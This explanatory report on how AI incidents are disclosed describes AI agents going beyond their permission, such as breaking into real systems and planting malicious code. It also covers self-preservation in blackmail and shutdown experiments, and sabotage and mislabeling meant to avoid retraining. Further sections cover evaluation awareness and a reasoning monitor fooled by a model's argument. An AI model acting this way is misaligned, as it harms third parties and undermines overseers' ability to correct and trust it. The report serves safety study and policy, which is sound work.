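AISI was more direct in August 2026. On 28 July its security staff had noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with software tools, had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. Seven models had attempted the exercise in 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

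The most serious actions came from a Mythos 5 agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have acted out of bounds in nine runs, or 21 per cent of its total, compared with 3 per cent for Sol. These rates are rough, partly because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

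The other five models, which AISI's post does not name, had no recorded violations in a combined 44 runs, an average of fewer than nine each. A model that broke the rules in a tenth of its runs would still have about a 39 per cent chance of completing nine runs without a violation. Kohno's worry about naming GM therefore applies here too, because readers who see two companies named may wrongly conclude that the others' products are safe.

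Naming the companies certainly affected the coverage. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, put both in the headline three days after the report. By the end of the month Anthropic had announced changes to how it and its partners test models, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in detail:

- It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until the testing organisations agreed to new practices.
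- It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.
- It asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that every task can be solved, and tell the model exactly which systems it may attack.

Anthropic already had its own reasons to change its practices before AISI's report named it, so the report may not have caused the change. On 30 July, five days before the report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. It had looked for such incidents because OpenAI announced that month that its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

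The clearest effect of publicity in this sequence is that one developer's disclosure led a competitor to search its own records. Toyota and Ford did nothing comparable in public after the university team's papers. OpenAI's name probably made the account more credible, but Anthropic needed to know only that a model could do such a thing, so an anonymous report with the same detail might have prompted the same search.

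There is even less reason to think that naming changed the models themselves. Anthropic simulated the kind of test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and made it impossible to solve within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. But Anthropic had begun overhauling its training in April, before any of these disclosures, and it found that the reasoning errors behind the incidents had been declining from model to model. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not show what they would do on the real internet.

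Outside scrutiny led Anthropic to find an incident that its own search had missed. The company had first examined about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote during a task. While collecting records for METR to review in August, it found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

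In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI widened that monitoring in response. Both reviews depended on the developer agreeing to give METR access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is partly about how staff may talk to an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

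OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff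 from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public can't settle this dispute, because neither side has published the messages in question. A company can have good reasons to restrict what employees send outside, including the security of the systems the evaluator is studying. But an evaluator relies on staff to explain records and point out what is missing. If employees think a badly judged message could get them fired, they will probably say less, even when the company has invited the evaluator in.

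Clear written terms might reduce that problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it.

Car-hacking researchers owned the cars they attacked, so neither GM nor Fiat Chrysler could end the work by withdrawing permission. AISI, by contrast, relies on developers for early access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI the usual early access, eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Later that month, AISI also went without early access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

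Kelly attributes this to a reported White House request that both companies withhold the models from the UK until American authorities had tested them, so it may not have been punishment for AISI's August report. Even so, an institute that can lose access to models has a reason to be careful about whom it embarrasses.

### Borrowing from software security

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argued that methods for reporting flaws in AI systems lagged far behind those for ordinary software. Someone who found a serious flaw often had no obvious place to report it and risked losing their account or facing legal action for looking for it. Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies.

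The first proposal is a standard report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and helps the developer reproduce it, along with rules for researchers' conduct during testing. The second is for every developer to run a disclosure programme that covers more than security bugs and promises not to punish people who test in good faith. The third is a shared body to pass reports to every company that might be affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. The CERT Coordination Center does similar work for software.

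Under this system, a researcher would always name the model to its developer and decide about publication later. That would have suited the university team, which could not show other carmakers whether their own cars were vulnerable.

Developers and evaluators have since taken up parts of the approach. AISI mentions programmes that pay outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards. Before publishing its incident report, AISI notified GitHub, the code-hosting service where the Mythos 5 agent had tried to plant malicious code, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Anthropic notified the organisations that its models had broken into, and says it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. These efforts are separate and voluntary, and none of them provides a way for one developer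 to warn all the others.

### Duties to report, and powers to order a remedy

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have gone beyond voluntary programmes and required developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
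| When the duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's law covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody and the agent deceived a stranger, not Anthropic.

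The reporting threshold is lower for carmakers, who must report a dangerous defect even if it has hurt nobody. If the same threshold applied to AI, developers would have to report many incidents that they now disclose by choice.

California will also withhold the names from the public. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, anonymised and combined. Like readers of the university papers, the public will learn roughly what went wrong but not whose model was involved.

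The law also protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to deal with it. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the protection may not cover the kind of contact Korbak described.

Neither state has created anything like a recall. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that reports an incident on time and leaves the model unchanged may not have broken the law. AISI has no power to order changes.

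The European Commission's powers come closest to NHTSA's. If its evaluation of a model raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, it can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises binding, much as NHTSA usually gets carmakers to declare recalls themselves. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

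### Where the comparison with cars fails

A developer that investigates its own model controls the first account of what happened. In July 2026 Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After two more months of analysis, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the company had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It published the correction and the full transcript so that others could check its analysis. A less open company could have stopped at the first explanation, and no outsider would have had the records to challenge it.

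A model's name also identifies a product less exactly than "2014 Jeep Cherokee" does. The Jeep was unaltered, but AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and with the developer's filters against hacking switched off, a combination that ordinary customers can't get. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, a Claude model with its safeguards in place, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A finding about AI therefore needs to include the model's version and safeguards, or it may alarm customers it doesn't apply to.

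Repairs are also harder to define for AI models than for cars. Fiat Chrysler could close a port, and anyone with the right equipment could check that it was closed. A developer can quickly add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, but the filter leaves the model's underlying tendency in place. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the copies that people download and run themselves, so it can't add a filter to them, and a recall order would do little.

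The most important difference from the car research may be that AI models from several developers often share the same fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour across developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The university team tested only one model of car, but an AI evaluator can run the same test on many companies' models, so it doesn't have to choose between singling out one company and naming none.

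Naming all the models would still be informative, because they differ in how often they misbehave. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a good deal. But a fair comparison requires similar access to every model. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reasoned about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

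## Staged scenes of AI misbehaviour and how they were received

In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in the same fictional office scenario. The study, *Agentic Misalignment*, is AI research's closest equivalent to the Jeep demonstration because it was easy to retell and named the models it tested. Sceptics objected that the researchers had staged the whole scenario.

### The blackmail scene

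The scene began as a test of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had described the month before in the Claude 4 system card. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) recalls in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this detail of the card caused a stir.

The researchers put each model in charge of email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and gave it the goal of serving American interests. Each model read in the emails that an executive named Kyle was going to wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to connect the two facts, but they could send emails without anyone's approval, and many threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

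Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later gave an example of the reasoning. The model acknowledged that its plan could be considered blackmail, called this "an ethical gray area", and chose the plan anyway because it could not serve its goal if it were wiped.

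The researchers then varied the scene to find out what drove the behaviour. Some models misbehaved when they faced only replacement, and some when they had only a conflict with the company over goals. No model misbehaved when both were absent. In other versions, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. In the most extreme version, many models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. Anthropic said it had seen nothing like this in real use.

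### What readers took from it

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that newspapers often covered findings of this kind with references to SkyNet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. A calmer briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, *Agentic misalignment* (2025), presented the study as a reason for companies to put guardrails around their AI systems, and mentioned that the offices were simulated. California's reporting law would not cover a repeat of the blackmail scene, because the law exempts deception in tests designed to produce deception.

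*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how such material affects the public. The experiment surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Ninety-seven of them read excerpts from three articles on its dangers, probably including Anthropic's account of the blackmail study.

After reading, those 97 people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000. They also had less confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising given what they had just read.

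The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing, because participants answered the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions each time, so some of the change may come from the questions. The survey also measured opinions only minutes after the reading and can't separate the effect of the blackmail story from that of the other warnings. Its participants were members of the public recruited online, whereas executives and regulators decided what to do in the car cases.

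### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, staged a simpler scene in which they gave 13 leading models maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example because it had overwritten the script.

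According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had a task to finish and had not been told that shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2 per cent when it said that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

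Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind revised the wording further. They told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by carrying on to the next task, and the models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A system trying to survive should resist more on learning this, so confusion about the instructions explains the result better than self-preservation does.

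Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was a single study, and that most of the trouble came from one of the 13 models. The last point holds only when the models were told to comply, since three resisted most of the time without that instruction. The finding still matters in practice because an operator in an emergency may not word a request carefully, and Thorstad agrees that developers should work on making such requests clear.

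### The charge that the scene does the work

Summerfield and colleagues, all twelve of them at AISI, published the fullest criticism of this research a month after the blackmail study. They criticised work on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing.

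Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely on anecdotes. In one much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website for the model.

Critics complain that the blackmail study's designers built its scene to produce blackmail. The designers had acknowledged in supplementary material that the scene closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A high rate of blackmail in such a scene shows that models can blackmail, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do so at work. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack control conditions, but that criticism is less fair to this study, which included a version with no threat and no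 conflict.

They make a similar point about shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between the two, and nobody would call that a danger to humanity. They argue that the shutdown result is alarming mainly because of its cover story, and the DeepMind experiment supports them.

Their last objection is to human terms such as "willing" and "pretending". A model can play many characters, so they liken it to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is no evidence of the actor's own wishes. The wording may matter less to the public than they fear. The other 718 people in Hou and colleagues' survey read neutral explanations of AI, written either with human terms or without them, and the wording made little or no difference to their answers on nearly every question. But those texts described AI in general, so the survey did not test whether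 people respond differently to "the model chose blackmail" and "the model produced a threatening email".

Critics had made the same complaint about the 2010 car paper, because its attack needed a wired connection to the car. The university team responded in 2011 by breaking into a car without one.

AI researchers can't copy that answer exactly. Nobody doubted that the Impala's brakes would fail on receiving the right message. The open question was whether a stranger could send it from outside, and one success settled that. Everyone also accepts that the models can write threats, but a single example can't show how often they would do so in ordinary work, which is what remains in dispute. Researchers also can't remove the setting, because a model produces nothing without an input. They can only replace a contrived setting with a more natural one, or change one feature of it and see whether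 the behaviour persists.

### Changing the scene

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote scenes closer to the way people now use AI agents. In one, a startup founder asks the agent on his laptop to tidy away the record of a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In another scene, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the 11 other models did anything covert, in a single run.

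Lynch and colleagues admit that they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenes to particular models, so they warn against using the rates of misbehaviour to rank companies.

In their most convincing experiment, they changed a single sentence of the prompt. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 per cent of calls. When told that the other label would do so, it gave the wrong label in 3 per cent. The transcripts were the same both times, so the stated consequence must have made the difference. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this sort of controlled comparison. It still has a selection problem, because the transcripts concerned mass surveillance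 and the welfare of AI systems, on which Claude models often take a moral stand.

Real incidents avoid the charge of staging. When a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The incident closely resembles the blackmail scene, though no researcher set it up. But it is one anecdote, and the agent's owner may have given it instructions that encouraged such behaviour.

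The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 are better evidence because investigators have full records of them. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 was told in its prompt for a hacking exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public store programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the code, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

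Tests led Anthropic to drop its first explanation, that Mythos 5 had simply believed it was in a simulation. If that belief had caused the behaviour, correcting it should have stopped the behaviour. In these tests, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, which saw the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

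AISI's researchers found something similar when they investigated their own July incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a public project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that in reconstructions the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that the scene is simulated. Fifteen months earlier, their colleagues at AISI had warned against reading too much into such scenes.

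These incidents are only partly comparable to the move from hacking a car by wire to hacking it by telephone. The victims were real, but the evaluators had asked the models to hack something. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, a standard practice that it has since dropped, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack.

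### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test because it can detect signs that it is being tested, whereas the Impala's brakes worked the same way whether or not a researcher was watching. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether the model's output mentions it or they infer it from other evidence.

In one version of the 2025 blackmail study, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scene was real before it acted. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the scene was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

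A small experiment on newer models did control what they read. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed (57 to 53 per cent). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if it holds up, an obvious test would show Fable 5.2 cheating about a fifth as often as a disguised one would.

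The most recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Because a model can suspect a test without acting differently, Anthropic examines its internal activity for signs that the awareness shaped a choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

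A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being graded, or worse if it decides that the people in front of it are fictional, which is the justification Mythos 5 used. A staged scene can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Publicity gave the blackmail scene its influence but probably also made it a worse test. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail study, so that the models could not have learned about it, but newer models may have. The Jerusalem Post reports that when Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text during simulated blackmail tests, the text sometimes showed that the model recognised the test without saying so. The Jeep demonstration did not have this problem, because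 Miller and Valasek's fame did not affect how the car's brakes worked.

Some policy researchers conclude that developers can no longer rely mainly on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls for gradual release, live monitoring and better handling of incidents. This approach would provide the natural settings that critics of staged scenes want, but real users would suffer the consequences of any failure that the developer did not catch in time.

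### Repairing a tendency

Anthropic had already noticed the blackmail problem while training Claude 4, so it did not need the publicity to learn of it. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did not cover models acting on their own through software tools. They think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related scene, Claude misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI a different name.

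If this explanation is right, the critics are right about a good deal, because the blackmail was a kind of role-play. But as The Next Web (2026) argued, the harm is the same whether or not the AI was playing a part.

The obvious fix, training the model on examples of good behaviour in scenes much like the test, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests of this kind. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set. Conversations in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma worked equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

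The Next Web reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test. By that measure, the problem was fixed about four months after the study was published. But a model that stops misbehaving in one scene may still misbehave in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after Anthropic trained it on close copies of the blackmail scene, although in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Opus 4.6, which came after Haiku 4.5 and so was among the models that scored zero, tampered with the startup's records in 8 of Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs.

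Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can do harm, because it removes the symptom that would have alerted the developer. Better evidence that a repair worked comes from running the model many times on each of several scenes that the developer kept out of training. Twenty clean runs are not many, since a model that tampered with records 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so.

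Even when a model improves on new scenes, the reason can be unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in reconstructions of the 2026 incidents, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

If the tendency remains, a developer can still block its effects, as Sprint did for the Jeep. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in trials. A different set of monitors, which check a model's written reasoning after the event for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's written argument that nothing around it was real was persuasive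 enough for the monitor to accept it.
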